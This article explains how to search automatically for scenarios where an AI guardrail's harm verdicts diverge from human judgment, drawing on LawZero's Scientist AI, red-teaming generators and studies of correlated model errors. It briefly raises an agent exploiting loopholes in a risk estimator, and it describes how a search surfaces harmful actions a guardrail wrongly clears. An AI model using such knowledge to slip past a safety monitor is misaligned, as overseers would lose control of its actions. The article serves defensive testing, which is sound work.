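# Automated search for disagreements between a model's harm verdicts and human judgment

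## What a harm verdict is, and why disagreements have to be searched for

A world model is an AI model that predicts what is true or what will happen, including the consequences of an action. Developers can use one to build a guardrail for another AI system. Before that system carries out an action or releases an answer, the world model estimates the probability that harm will follow. This estimate is called a harm verdict, and the guardrail blocks the action or answer if it is too high. To give a good verdict, the world model has to predict what the action leads to and classify as harm what people consider harm. If it fails at either, its verdict differs from the judgment of human raters, sometimes in situations that no tester thought to write down.

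Automated search looks for those situations. A program, a language model or a person with tools proposes scenarios, and the model under test (the target model) returns a verdict on each. An optimizer steers the proposals toward scenarios where the model's verdict differs from human judgment. New raters then check the scenarios the search finds.

### The Scientist AI predictor and its guardrail

One detailed proposal for such a guardrail comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Scientist AI" built around a Predictor, $Q$. A query to the Predictor is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the context and $y$ is a statement that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". The Predictor returns $Q(y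 \mid x)$, its estimate of the probability that $y$ is true given $x$. Training pushes this estimate toward a Bayesian posterior, $P_n$, which gives the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign after updating a broad prior on the $n$ training records.

Harm enters as one more statement. The designers describe a harmful event $H$ in natural language, for instance that the system has reduced people's ability to shut it down, and the guardrail queries the Predictor about $H$ twice, once supposing that the system releases its output and once supposing that it withholds it. It then compares the two answers in log-odds, where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and withholds the output if

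$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold}) \;\geq\; \alpha .$$

Here $c$ is the context at the time of use and $\alpha$ is a threshold that the designers choose. The rule concerns the harm that a release adds, not the total. With $\alpha = 0.5$, if release would raise the probability of $H$ from 1% to 2%, the excess is 0.70 and the guardrail withholds the output. If release would raise it from 60% to 65%, the excess is 0.21 and the guardrail releases the output, although harm is more likely than not. The rule also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. Where withholding carries its own risk, as with a medical alert, Bengio and colleagues say the threshold needs a separate analysis.

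The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose guarded use would still raise the odds of $H$ beyond a set limit. The argument concerns hidden goals. A Predictor would have to underestimate risk in a coordinated way over many queries to bring about a harm that is hard to reach by accident. Such patterns are rare among possible Predictors, and training never rewards an answer for its consequences. As an illustration, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. On the same assumption, however, one Predictor in a hundred still makes a particular error, and a single error is enough to cause some harms.

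The paper's safety argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the press release, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), repeats this exclusion. The safety argument also leaves open whether $P_n$, the ideal target, recognizes the relevant hazards, since the training data may not contain enough information about them. The accuracy argument leaves a similar gap, because it concludes only that confident errors become rare across the queries met in use as training goes on. Bengio and colleagues add that any Predictor with finite training may remain overconfident on some unusual queries. A Predictor could therefore meet all the theorems' conditions and still mistakenly clear a harmful action.

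Judging each action at the moment of use predates this design. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes it because nobody can test an AI system in every possible context. For each context, the method computes an upper bound on the probability of harm and rejects the action if the bound is too high. Several hypotheses about the world usually fit past data but make different predictions, so the method looks for one that is pessimistic but still plausible, and uses its harm probability to bound the probability under the true, unknown hypothesis. The simulations covered toy settings in which the exact Bayesian calculation is feasible.

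*Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio's plain-language account of that work, describes ordinary safety tests as spot checks, which can reveal a problem but can also miss one. A guardrail that evaluates every action avoids this difficulty for the agent it monitors, but it relies on a learned estimator that people can also only spot-check. Bengio leaves several problems open, including errors in the learned estimator, massive overestimates of harm, and the chance that the agent proposing the actions has learned to exploit loopholes in the estimator.

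LawZero does not appear to have published a test of its guardrail since July 2026. Its research page listed three works in late November: an experiment on whether language models notice disturbances to their internal activations, a non-technical overview of the Scientist AI, and an earlier paper on the risks of AI agents. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (10 November 2026), the Scientist AI will first be used to guard other AI systems, and LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

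The nearest evidence comes from other people's models. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven language models predicted risk from recorded runs of AI agents doing digital office work and simulated household tasks. Accuracy was often fairly good, but recall, the share of risky cases that a model flagged, was weak. Accuracy can be high when recall is low because most actions are harmless. If 20 actions in 1,000 are risky, a model that flags nothing is 98% accurate. For several models, recall dropped sharply when they had to predict risk beyond the current action. The reference labels came from the benchmarks' own safety checks rather than a panel of raters, so the test measures missed rule violations and provides little evidence about disagreement with people.

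### Putting a verdict beside human ratings

To measure that disagreement, take a scenario $s$ and a defined population of raters: adults in one country, say, or hospital nurses. Suppose every one of them answers whether the action in $s$ is harmful. The spread of their answers is the rating distribution of $s$. On a five-point scale it consists of five shares. For a yes-or-no question a single number is enough, $h(s)$, the share of the population that answers "harmful". Testers never observe $h(s)$ itself. They ask $m$ people, count the $k$ who answer "harmful" and use $k/m$, which for a panel of five can take only six values. With $q(s)$ for the target model's verdict, the gap is

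$$g(s) = q(s) - h(s).$$

A negative gap means that the model puts the harm lower than the raters do.

A guardrail turns its score into a decision with a threshold $\tau$, and a panel of raters decides by majority rule. A false clearance is a scenario with $q(s) < \tau$ and $h(s) > \tfrac12$, meaning the target model labels it safe but most raters judge it harmful. A false alarm is the reverse, with $q(s) \geq \tau$ and $h(s) < \tfrac12$. The majority rule is a convention, and a tester who wants clear cases can instead require 80% of the raters to agree. This excludes most contested cases, where competent raters are divided.

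The formula can give a large gap even when neither the model nor the raters are wrong, because its two terms can measure different things. Suppose a software agent at a clinic is about to delete the only backup of the appointment database before an upgrade. Such upgrades fail one time in five, and after a failure patients would miss their chemotherapy. The target model is asked for the probability that patients will miss treatment and returns 0.2. The raters are asked whether the action is harmful, and all of them say yes, because nobody should take such a risk with other people's treatment. The formula gives $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$, close to the largest gap possible, but the 0.2 is the probability of an event and the 1 is the share of people who condemn an action. An optimizer told to maximize $|g(s)|$ would collect thousands of cases like this.

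The subtraction makes sense only if the model and the raters answered the same question. One way to ensure this is to ask the model for the probability that a randomly chosen member of the population would call the action harmful. The correct answer is $h(s)$, so any gap is an error. But this tests the model's forecast of what people say, while the guardrail acts on the probability of harm itself. The Scientist AI is designed to separate the two. Its training data mark "someone claimed that X" and "X" as different kinds of statement, and Bengio and colleagues intend queries about harm to be of the factual kind. A Predictor could be excellent at forecasting raters' answers and poor at forecasting harm, or the reverse.

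Alternatively, we can keep the guardrail's question and ask the raters to estimate the probability of the event. Their average estimate then replaces $h(s)$, but it is a less reliable reference, because few people have a good sense of the difference between a risk of 1% and one of 3%. Another option is to state the outcome in the scenario (the upgrade failed, forty patients missed treatment) and ask both the raters and the guardrail only whether it counts as harm. Neither side then has to forecast anything, so any remaining disagreement is about the meaning of "harm". Separating this from disagreement about forecasts also helps to diagnose a case later.

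LawZero's rule adds a complication because it is based on how much releasing an output would raise the probability of harm compared with abstaining. In the earlier example, where release would raise that probability from 60% to 65%, raters who read only the scenario may well call the output harmful while the guardrail lets it pass. To apply the same rule, the raters would have to compare release with abstaining.

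Even when the model and the raters answer well-matched questions, the raters are not necessarily right, because what counts as harm is partly a matter of values. Bengio and colleagues treat the choice of $H$ as a normative decision for people to make, and they do not claim that their system is guaranteed to converge on moral truth. A gap on a well-matched question therefore shows that the model and the raters differ, but determining who is right takes further work.

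### The gaps that cross the threshold

A gap between the model's verdict and the human reference matters most to a guardrail when the two fall on opposite sides of its threshold, even if the gap is small. Under the earlier rule with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a 1% probability of harm if the system withholds its output, the guardrail tolerates a probability of up to about 1.6% on release. If the model's verdict is 1.2% and a sound estimate would be 3%, the gap is under two percentage points, but it causes a false clearance, in which the guardrail releases an output it should withhold. If the verdict is 40% and the sound estimate is 95%, the gap is about thirty times as large, but the guardrail withholds the output either way.

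False clearances are the more serious of the two errors, because the harmful action goes ahead. False alarms are also a problem, and a safety score alone can hide it. Zhao and colleagues ran an office-work agent with a guardrail and then inverted the guardrail's predictions. The agent's task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7, but its safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1 out of 100, because an agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules. An agent can therefore have a good overall safety score even when the verdicts are systematically wrong, so testers have to look at the verdicts themselves.

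### The cost of testing at random

The obvious way to look is to draw scenarios at random, have people rate them and compare. Let $r$ be the share of scenarios on which the target model gives a false clearance. The probability that $N$ independent draws contain none of them is $(1-r)^N$. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) uses this formula for world models that a language model writes as program code: a check by random play can pass such a model although it gets a rarely triggered rule wrong. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs $(1-r)^N \leq 0.05$, or

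$$N \;\geq\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{r}.$$

If the model fails on 1 scenario in 100,000, a test of about 300,000 scenarios would find three failures on average. If five people each spent a minute rating every scenario, the ratings would take 25,000 hours, more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. A more realistic test of 1,000 scenarios would have a 1% chance of finding any failures.

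Whether a failure rate of one in 100,000 is tolerable depends on how often people use the system. At that rate, a guardrail that checks ten million actions would let about a hundred harmful ones through. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that queries in deployment often outnumber test queries by orders of magnitude, which is one reason evaluations miss failures even when the test queries resemble the real ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies harmful outputs with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, a range in which plain sampling is computationally infeasible even without human raters. At the lower end, the formula gives a required sample of three billion draws.

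The rate $r$ also depends on where the scenarios come from. An agent that has learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator, the worry on Bengio's list, may trigger the estimator's errors far more often than a random test would suggest.

The same dependence makes a search worthwhile. Statisticians who study rare events skew their sampling toward the event instead of waiting for it. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* recommends something equivalent for world models, which is to test them on the situations that competent play reaches, where the rare rule matters. If a scenario generator can raise the share of false clearances from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, about 300 rated scenarios are enough for the same 95% chance. But to steer toward disagreement, the generator needs some signal of what people would say about each scenario it tries, including the many it discards. Running the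 target model on all of them is practical, but having people rate them all is not, so the search needs a stand-in for the raters while it runs.

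## What the search maximizes, and what stands in for human judgment

With unlimited raters, the search would be an ordinary optimization problem. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of scenarios worth testing, for instance every situation that a clinic's software agent could plausibly meet. To find false clearances, an optimizer would look among the scenarios that the target model clears for the one that most people condemn:

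$$\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \; h(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q(s) < \tau .$$

To find false alarms, the search would minimize $h(s)$ subject to $q(s) \geq \tau$. A softer version drops the constraint and maximizes the gap $h(s) - q(s)$, so the optimizer can make measurable progress before it crosses the threshold.

The human judgment $h(s)$ is difficult to obtain because an optimizer evaluates its objective at every step. In an illustration from *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020), the search for test images took 373 steps to produce a single image. If a search for harm scenarios took as many, and five people each spent a minute on every step, one candidate case would require 31 hours of rating, and the search would have to wait for people 373 times.

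Practical searches therefore replace $h$ with something cheaper, $\hat h$. What they maximize then has two parts:

$$\hat h(s) - q(s) = \big[h(s) - q(s)\big] + \big[\hat h(s) - h(s)\big].$$

The first bracket is the gap between human judgment and the target model's verdicts. The second is the error of the stand-in for human judgment. The optimizer raises whichever is easier, so some of its findings are only the stand-in's mistakes. Where the second bracket is negative, it hides a real gap. Testers can choose among five kinds of stand-in, which differ in cost and in where their error is large.

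### Edited scenarios, model judges and rating predictors

The cheapest approach reuses ratings that people have already given. The tester takes a rated scenario $s_0$, applies an edit $e$ that should not affect its harmfulness, such as a paraphrase or a change of names, and assumes that the label survives:

$$\hat h(e(s_0)) = h(s_0).$$

For a seed that raters call harmful, the search then maximizes $h(s_0) - q(e(s_0))$ over the possible edits. This is a form of what software testers call metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between two outputs instead of the correctness of one. People rate each seed once, and testing an edit after that requires only a run of the target model. However, the search stays close to scenarios that people have already written.

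The assumption that an edit leaves the human verdict unchanged is also fragile. It is common in tests of image classifiers, but Golan and colleagues point out that it is guaranteed to hold only when the change is too small to matter. After a larger change, people and the classifier may agree that the picture now shows something else. In text, even the smallest edit can matter. Changing "10 mg of morphine" to "100 mg" adds one character and turns a routine dose into a potentially fatal one. The search tends to select edits that cause this kind of label drift, because an accurate target model changes its verdict on exactly those edits that changed the harm.

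Testers can add automatic filters that reject edits that seem to change a text's meaning. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) compared such filters with human judgment on tasks other than harm. One filter used a model that predicts whether one text follows from another, and people confirmed the label for 94.7% of the variants it accepted. The combined filter overrated crude edits, such as random insertions, while rewrites by a language model did better when people checked them.

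Using a language model as the judge removes the need for seeds. The tester describes the question and the rater population in a prompt and takes the judge's answer $J(s)$ as $\hat h(s)$, so the objective becomes $J(s) - q(s)$. This works on any scenario a generator can produce and requires one model call per scenario. But judges' answers differ from one another as well as from human ratings, so the choice of judge affects what the search finds.

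In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models of the time whether 5,000 answers complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as non-compliant, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Each pair of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Shifting the strictest judge's threshold would not remove the disagreement, because which judge was stricter varied from case to case. Most of the disagreements the team examined came from different readings of the same rule.

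Testers can also train a model on the ratings themselves. If $k_i$ of $m_i$ raters answered "harmful" on scenario $s_i$, they fit a predictor $f_\theta$ by maximizing the likelihood of those answers:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \Big[ k_i \ln f_\theta(s_i) + (m_i - k_i) \ln\big(1 - f_\theta(s_i)\big) \Big].$$

The search then maximizes $f_\theta(s) - q(s)$. Each predictor estimates the answers of one population, so testers can train one for nurses and another for patients. Most of the work comes at the start, because collecting five one-minute ratings for each of 10,000 scenarios takes about 830 hours.

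A rating predictor learns from scenarios that people wrote and rated, and it is least reliable on scenarios unlike those. The search moves toward such unfamiliar scenarios, where the predicted rating can be high because of a feature that human raters would ignore. The reward models that developers use to train chatbots on human preferences have the same well-known problem. If the target model's developers used the same ratings, the target may also be unreliable on the same scenarios. Testers can retrain the predictor on new human ratings of the cases it got wrong, but then the search depends on human raters again.

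### A second model in place of the raters

A tester can also search for inputs on which the target and a second model give different answers, and have people rate only the finished cases. This avoids estimating human judgment while the search runs. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, who study human vision, call inputs on which models disagree controversial stimuli.

They wanted to know which of several neural networks classifies images most as people do. Ordinary test images could not settle this, because accurate networks mostly agree on them. So they synthesized images that split a pair of networks. For networks $A$ and $B$ and two classes, say the digits 3 and 7, the score of an image $x$ is

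$$c(x) = \min\{\, p_A(3 \mid x),\; 1 - p_A(7 \mid x),\; p_B(7 \mid x),\; 1 - p_B(3 \mid x) \,\}.$$

The score is high only if network $A$ detects a 3 and no 7 while network $B$ detects a 7 and no 3. It equals the smallest of the four terms, so high confidence from $B$ cannot make up for low confidence from $A$. The search started from random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised a smoothed version of the score. Golan and colleagues counted an image as controversial if it scored at least 0.75. For some combinations of digits and networks, the search never reached that threshold. If two networks assign exactly the same images to each class, no controversial image exists for them.

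With a single yes-or-no question about harm, the four terms reduce to two. If $r(s)$ is the second model's verdict, a tester looking for false clearances maximizes

$$c(s) = \min\{\, 1 - q(s),\; r(s) \,\},$$

which is high when the target model clears a scenario and the second model condemns it.

Whatever people then answer, at least one of the models must be wrong, because two incompatible answers cannot both match the same reference. For probabilities, the triangle inequality turns this into a number:

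$$|q(s) - r(s)| \;\leq\; |q(s) - h(s)| + |h(s) - r(s)| .$$

At least one verdict therefore differs from $h(s)$ by at least half of $|q(s) - r(s)|$. If the verdicts are 0.1 and 0.9, one of them is off by at least 0.4. The inequality doesn't show which one, and if the second model is poor, many of the results can be its own errors. On a contested case with $h(s) = 0.5$, both verdicts are off by 0.4, although neither is a clear mistake. Most of the computation goes to running two models at every step. Since people rate only the final cases, a tester can use a large panel for each.

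In the first human test, Golan and colleagues compared nine networks trained on handwritten digits. Thirty people rated 720 synthesized images, 20 for each of the 36 pairs of networks, and 100 ordinary digits. For each image, they rated how likely each digit was to be present, and they could report several digits or none. The team then correlated each network's outputs with each person's ratings. A generative network, which models what images of each digit look like rather than only learning to separate the digits, matched the ratings best. The average ratings of the other participants still predicted a person's ratings better than any network did.

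A second experiment used seven networks and small photographs of animals and vehicles, with 420 synthesized and 60 ordinary images. The team ran it twice, each time with new synthesized images and 30 new people. A network that combined classification with a generative component did best on average, but again no network predicted a person's judgments as well as other people's judgments did.

On the ordinary digits alone, by contrast, plain classifiers matched people better than the generative network did. When the search set two plain classifiers against each other, it often produced images that looked meaningless to people but in which each network confidently detected a digit, so both were wrong. One of these classifiers made this kind of error even though it had also trained on images without digits. Since all these classifiers had learned from human labels, the result is also a warning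 that a rating predictor can be nearly perfect on ordinary cases and still be inaccurate on cases that an optimizer has constructed.

The method also works on text. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, asked 100 English speakers which of two sentences they were more likely to come across, and compared their choices with those of nine language models. The models tended to prefer the same sentence in random pairs from Reddit, so those pairs revealed no significant differences in how well the models matched people's choices. Many differences appeared when the pairs were chosen because two models disagreed.

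The team then replaced words in real sentences to lower the probability one model gave them while keeping the other's at least as high as before. One result was "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". People preferred the original sentences, even where the strongest models rated the altered versions at least as likely. A relatively weak second model could be enough to expose such an error in a strong one, which is useful for testing a guardrail because the target may already be the strongest model available.

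The most direct comparison with ordinary testing comes from a study of face judgments. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, took six networks with the same architecture but different training, such as identifying faces or recognizing objects. They asked which one best predicts how different two faces look to people. Their objective scores a whole set of faces, $\xi$. In simplified form it is

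$$U(\xi) = \sum_m p(m)\, f\Big( \psi_{m,m}(\xi) - \max_{m' \neq m} \psi_{m,m'}(\xi) \Big).$$

Here $p(m)$ is the prior probability that network $m$ is the best model of people. The term $\psi_{m,m'}$ measures how well network $m'$ would predict the answers if people judged as network $m$ does. For $\psi_{m,m}$, the prediction comes from a second copy of $m$ with a different random start. The function $f(x) = -e^{-10x}$ heavily penalizes sets on which the wrong network would predict the answers better than the right one.

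Each of three groups of 30 people judged one set of faces. With randomly drawn faces, no network was significantly better than all the others. A set that ran systematically from identical to very different faces also failed to distinguish the networks, because all six came close to the best achievable score, although people's answers were highly consistent. On the controversial set, a network trained to recover the 3D model behind a picture of a face significantly outperformed the other five, and a second synthesized set gave the same result.

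This network may have had an advantage because the test faces came from the same 3D generator it had learned to invert. Golan and colleagues describe controversial stimuli as a "magnifying glass" for differences between models, so they use the scores to compare models, not as an absolute benchmark. Similarly, a search that finds 200 false clearances does not show how common false clearances are.

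Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to the behavior of chatbots on a much larger scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, such as "task adherence" and "business optimization", and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. Twelve models from four companies answered. Another model scored each answer from 0, if it strongly opposed a value, to 6, if it strongly favored it. With $a_i^v$ for the score of model $i$ on value $v$, the disagreement on request $x$ within a group of models $M$ is the larger of two standard deviations:

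$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \operatorname{SD}\big(\{a_i^v\}_{i \in M}\big).$$

At the team's threshold of 1.5, at least two models differ by three points or more. Of about 300,000 distinct requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

To test whether disagreement indicates a problem, Zhang and colleagues used five OpenAI models that are all supposed to follow the Model Spec. By majority vote, the three judges flagged all five answers for 0.7% of the requests on which the models disagreed little and 9.7% of those on which they disagreed most. In the cases the team examined closely, the rules were often at fault. For some requests, refusing violates the rule to assume good intentions and helping violates a safety rule. A search for disagreements about harm could likewise find scenarios for which "harmful" has no settled meaning. Because the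 judges were language models, the test does not establish that people would have flagged the same answers.

### The target model's own forecast of the raters

LawZero's design suggests another stand-in. This is an inference from the design, not a method that Bengio and colleagues propose or test. Because the Predictor's training data distinguish "someone claimed that X" from "X", a tester could put two questions to the same model:

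$$q(s) = Q(\text{the action is harmful} \mid s), \qquad \hat h(s) = Q(\text{a random rater called the action harmful} \mid s),$$

and search for scenarios where $\hat h(s) - q(s)$ is large. Bengio and colleagues remark that queries about claims "would only tell us what a human would say". For a guardrail this is a drawback, but for a search it is the missing quantity. They do suggest contrasting the two forms of a query, though for another purpose, which is to check that the Predictor keeps their meanings apart. The search would need no ratings and no second model, only two extra queries per scenario at most.

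In some of the disagreements the search finds, the Predictor would be right. Suppose a nurse gives a dying patient a large but standard palliative dose of morphine. The Predictor might forecast that 80% of lay raters will call this harmful, but put the probability of harm at 5%. The gap is large because the Predictor is designed to depart from what people say when they are mistaken.

The more serious weakness is that the two answers depend on each other. Whenever a training record contains someone's claim that X, the design requires the truth of X to be among the possible explanations, so the forecast of what people say rests partly on the estimate of what is true. If the Predictor mistakes a dangerous scenario for a safe one, it will tend to forecast that raters call it safe too, and the gap between the two answers closes. In the clinic example, a Predictor without the information that such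 upgrades often fail would give a low answer to both questions. Comparing the answers can reveal a difference between people's opinions and the verdict that the model has learned about, but not a hazard missing from both answers.

### Errors that the target and its stand-in share

Each of the five stand-ins has a version of this weakness. Let $e_q = q - h$ be the target's error and $e_{\hat h} = \hat h - h$ the stand-in's. The search sees only the difference,

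$$\hat h(s) - q(s) = e_{\hat h}(s) - e_q(s).$$

If people condemn an action almost unanimously and both models underestimate this by 0.7, the models agree, so the score is zero and the search passes over the action. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte note that an image that fools one network may also fool the other. A search that edits scenarios can miss errors too, when an edit turns a harmless scenario into a harmful one and the target model still judges it harmless. The tester assumes that the edit left the correct label unchanged and records the verdict as consistent.

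In one example from Zhang and colleagues, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. They interpret this as a violation of the Model Spec's rule that models should present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Because the models agreed, a search for disagreement among them would not have flagged the request.

Strong language models often make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate on a general test set, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

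These averages give a rough idea of what a search would miss if one such model were the target and another the stand-in. For error rates $\varepsilon_q$ and $\varepsilon_r$ and correlation $\rho$,

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \varepsilon_q \varepsilon_r + \rho \sqrt{\varepsilon_q (1 - \varepsilon_q)\, \varepsilon_r (1 - \varepsilon_r)} .$$

If each is wrong on 80 items in 1,000, they are wrong together on about 48, and the search can detect only the target's other 32 errors. On a set of answer pairs about safety, the three models averaged 71% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.60. By the same formula, the search would miss more than 70% of the target's errors on that set.

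Some of this overlap may come from faulty reference labels, since when a label is wrong, all the models that answer correctly are marked wrong together. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation among ten smaller models rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. This is less reassuring for the strong models because they were wrong on only about 8% of the general items, so a few bad labels could account for much of their apparent overlap.

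A weaker stand-in exposes more of the target's errors but also adds many of its own. In the same study, the errors of strong models and small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had an average correlation of only 0.07. If a small model with 66% accuracy is the stand-in, the search can detect about 44 of the target's 80 errors instead of 32. But the small model also disagrees with the target on about 300 items where the target is right. Only one in eight disagreements points to a target error, compared with one in two for the strong stand-in, and people have to sort through all the disagreements.

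Choosing a model from another developer may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they have the same developer or base architecture. But Hossain and colleagues tested newer models and found almost no difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between strong models from different companies and 0.40 among three versions of Google's Gemini. In both studies, more accurate models shared more of their errors.

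Different kinds of judges can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with commercial "decision models", which are cheaper and faster, on tasks where human raters had applied a scoring guide. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Possible reasons include overly literal reading, unwritten conventions that the raters followed, and similarities in the models' training, but the data could not show which were responsible.

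When the target and the stand-in make the same error, the score stays low, so testers have to look for shared errors among low-scoring scenarios. They can set aside part of the rating budget for a random sample of scenarios that both call safe. As with any random test, a few hundred ratings can reveal common shared errors but cannot rule out rare ones.

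## Generating scenarios with language models

Once testers have a stand-in for human judgment, they usually use a language model to generate the scenarios. Most of what researchers know about such generators comes from red teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make a chatbot misbehave. The generator can propose and improve texts in the same ways in a search for disagreement about harm, which scores the gap $\hat h(s) - q(s)$ instead of a chatbot's replies. Experiments on chatbots therefore show how these methods behave, although the success rates may not carry over to a guardrail.

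### Prompts and rewrites

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, built the loop that later work extends. A language model writes a test case, the target model responds, and a classifier scores the response. They tested a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters and used the classifier to estimate how offensive its replies were.

In the simplest version, the generator continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone. Of half a million such questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. A tester of harm verdicts could use the same kind of prompt to generate decisions that a building's control software might make. Direct prompting needs no seed cases or training, and the team typically found a working prompt for a new behavior in a few minutes. However, without further guidance, a language model mostly writes about common situations,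 which testers are likely to have thought of already.

The next step is to reuse the questions that drew offensive replies. Perez and colleagues drew five earlier questions as examples for the prompt, with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the classifier's score for the reply and $T = 0.1$. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to become an example as one whose reply scored 0.1. This raised the share of offensive replies and kept the questions about as varied as before. Fine-tuning the generator on the successful questions raised the share by a similar amount but made the questions less varied.

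A tester can also give the generator a single seed case and ask for a changed version. If a model judge or a rating predictor scores each new version, the rewrite does not have to keep the same level of harm, so a search can start from a harmless scenario and reach one that most people would condemn.

### A search in three rounds

If the gap is the only criterion, the search tends to return many copies of one finding, or text that nobody would write. Testers therefore add a term for novelty and a term for plausibility. One way to combine them is

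$$F(s) = \underbrace{\hat h(s) - q(s)}_{\text{gap}} \;+\; \lambda \underbrace{\min_{a \in A} d(s, a)}_{\text{novelty}} \;+\; \mu \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{|s|} \ln p_{\text{ref}}(s)}_{\text{plausibility}} .$$

Here $A$ is the set of scenarios that the search has kept so far, and $d$ is the distance between the embeddings of two texts, which are numerical representations of their meaning. The plausibility term is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under an ordinary language model. The tester chooses the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a novelty bonus of this kind to red teaming.

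In an invented seed scenario, a building's control software lowers the heating in an empty office to 12 °C at night. The stand-in and the target both classify this as safe. In each round, the generator writes two variants of the last scenario kept, and the search keeps the variant with the higher score. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\mu = 0.05$, three rounds might go as follows.

| Round | Variant | $\hat h$ | $q$ | Gap | Novelty | Plausibility | $F$ |
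|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An empty warehouse instead of the office | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −3 | −0.12 |
| 1 | An occupied block of flats (kept) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −3 | 0.11 |
| 2 | The same flats, cooled to −80 °C | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.20 | −4 | −0.15 |
| 2 | Flats for retired people, in January (kept) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −3 | 0.40 |
| 3 | A string of unconnected words | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.90 | −12 | 0.28 |
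| 3 | Flats in January, most tenants over 85 (kept) | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.10 | −3 | 0.49 |

The version at −80 °C is the most harmful, but the search drops it because the target also judges it harmful. In the last round, the target gives a lower verdict when the text states the tenants' ages than when it calls them retired, which widens the gap. Without the plausibility term, the string of unconnected words would have scored highest in that round, at 0.88 to 0.64, and the novelty term would have helped it. The surviving scenario is only a candidate case, because 0.80 is the stand-in's estimate and no person has rated the text.

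### An archive of varied cases

With a novelty term, the tester must decide how much weight to give variety relative to the gap. An archive avoids this decision because scenarios compete only with others of the same kind. The usual algorithm is MAP-Elites, which *DéjàQ* (2026) uses to write practice problems for language models. The tester divides the space of scenarios into cells, for instance by setting, kind of harm and affected group. At each step, the algorithm draws a scenario from the archive, has the generator rewrite it, assigns the result to a cell and scores it. The algorithm stores the new scenario if the cell is empty, and otherwise keeps whichever of the two scores higher.

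Ten settings, six kinds of harm and five affected groups make 300 cells, so the search returns up to 300 scenarios, each with the largest gap found so far for its combination. A scenario with a small gap can still be useful as a starting point for later rewrites. The block-of-flats scenario from the first round has a gap of only 0.20, but it would keep its cell until the search found a scenario with a larger gap for the same combination.

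*EliteReplay* (2026) measured the benefit on problem-solving tasks, where an automatic check verifies each solution. Eight rounds of rewriting increased the number of filled cells in the archive from 1,132 to 2,708. Two solutions to the same question used different strategies in 66.2% of pairs from the archive, compared with 45.5% of pairs from independent sampling with the same budget of 72,000 attempts.

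A nearly full archive may still lack the worst case. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) simulated a grid of 576 cells with a known worst possible failure in each cell. They ran the search and repaired each cell it reached. With 96% of the cells repaired, the worst remaining failure was still 62% as severe as the worst at the start. With one cell left, it was 15% as severe. The share of filled cells limits how many cells can still hold a serious failure, but without further assumptions it does not limit how severe the worst of those failures is.

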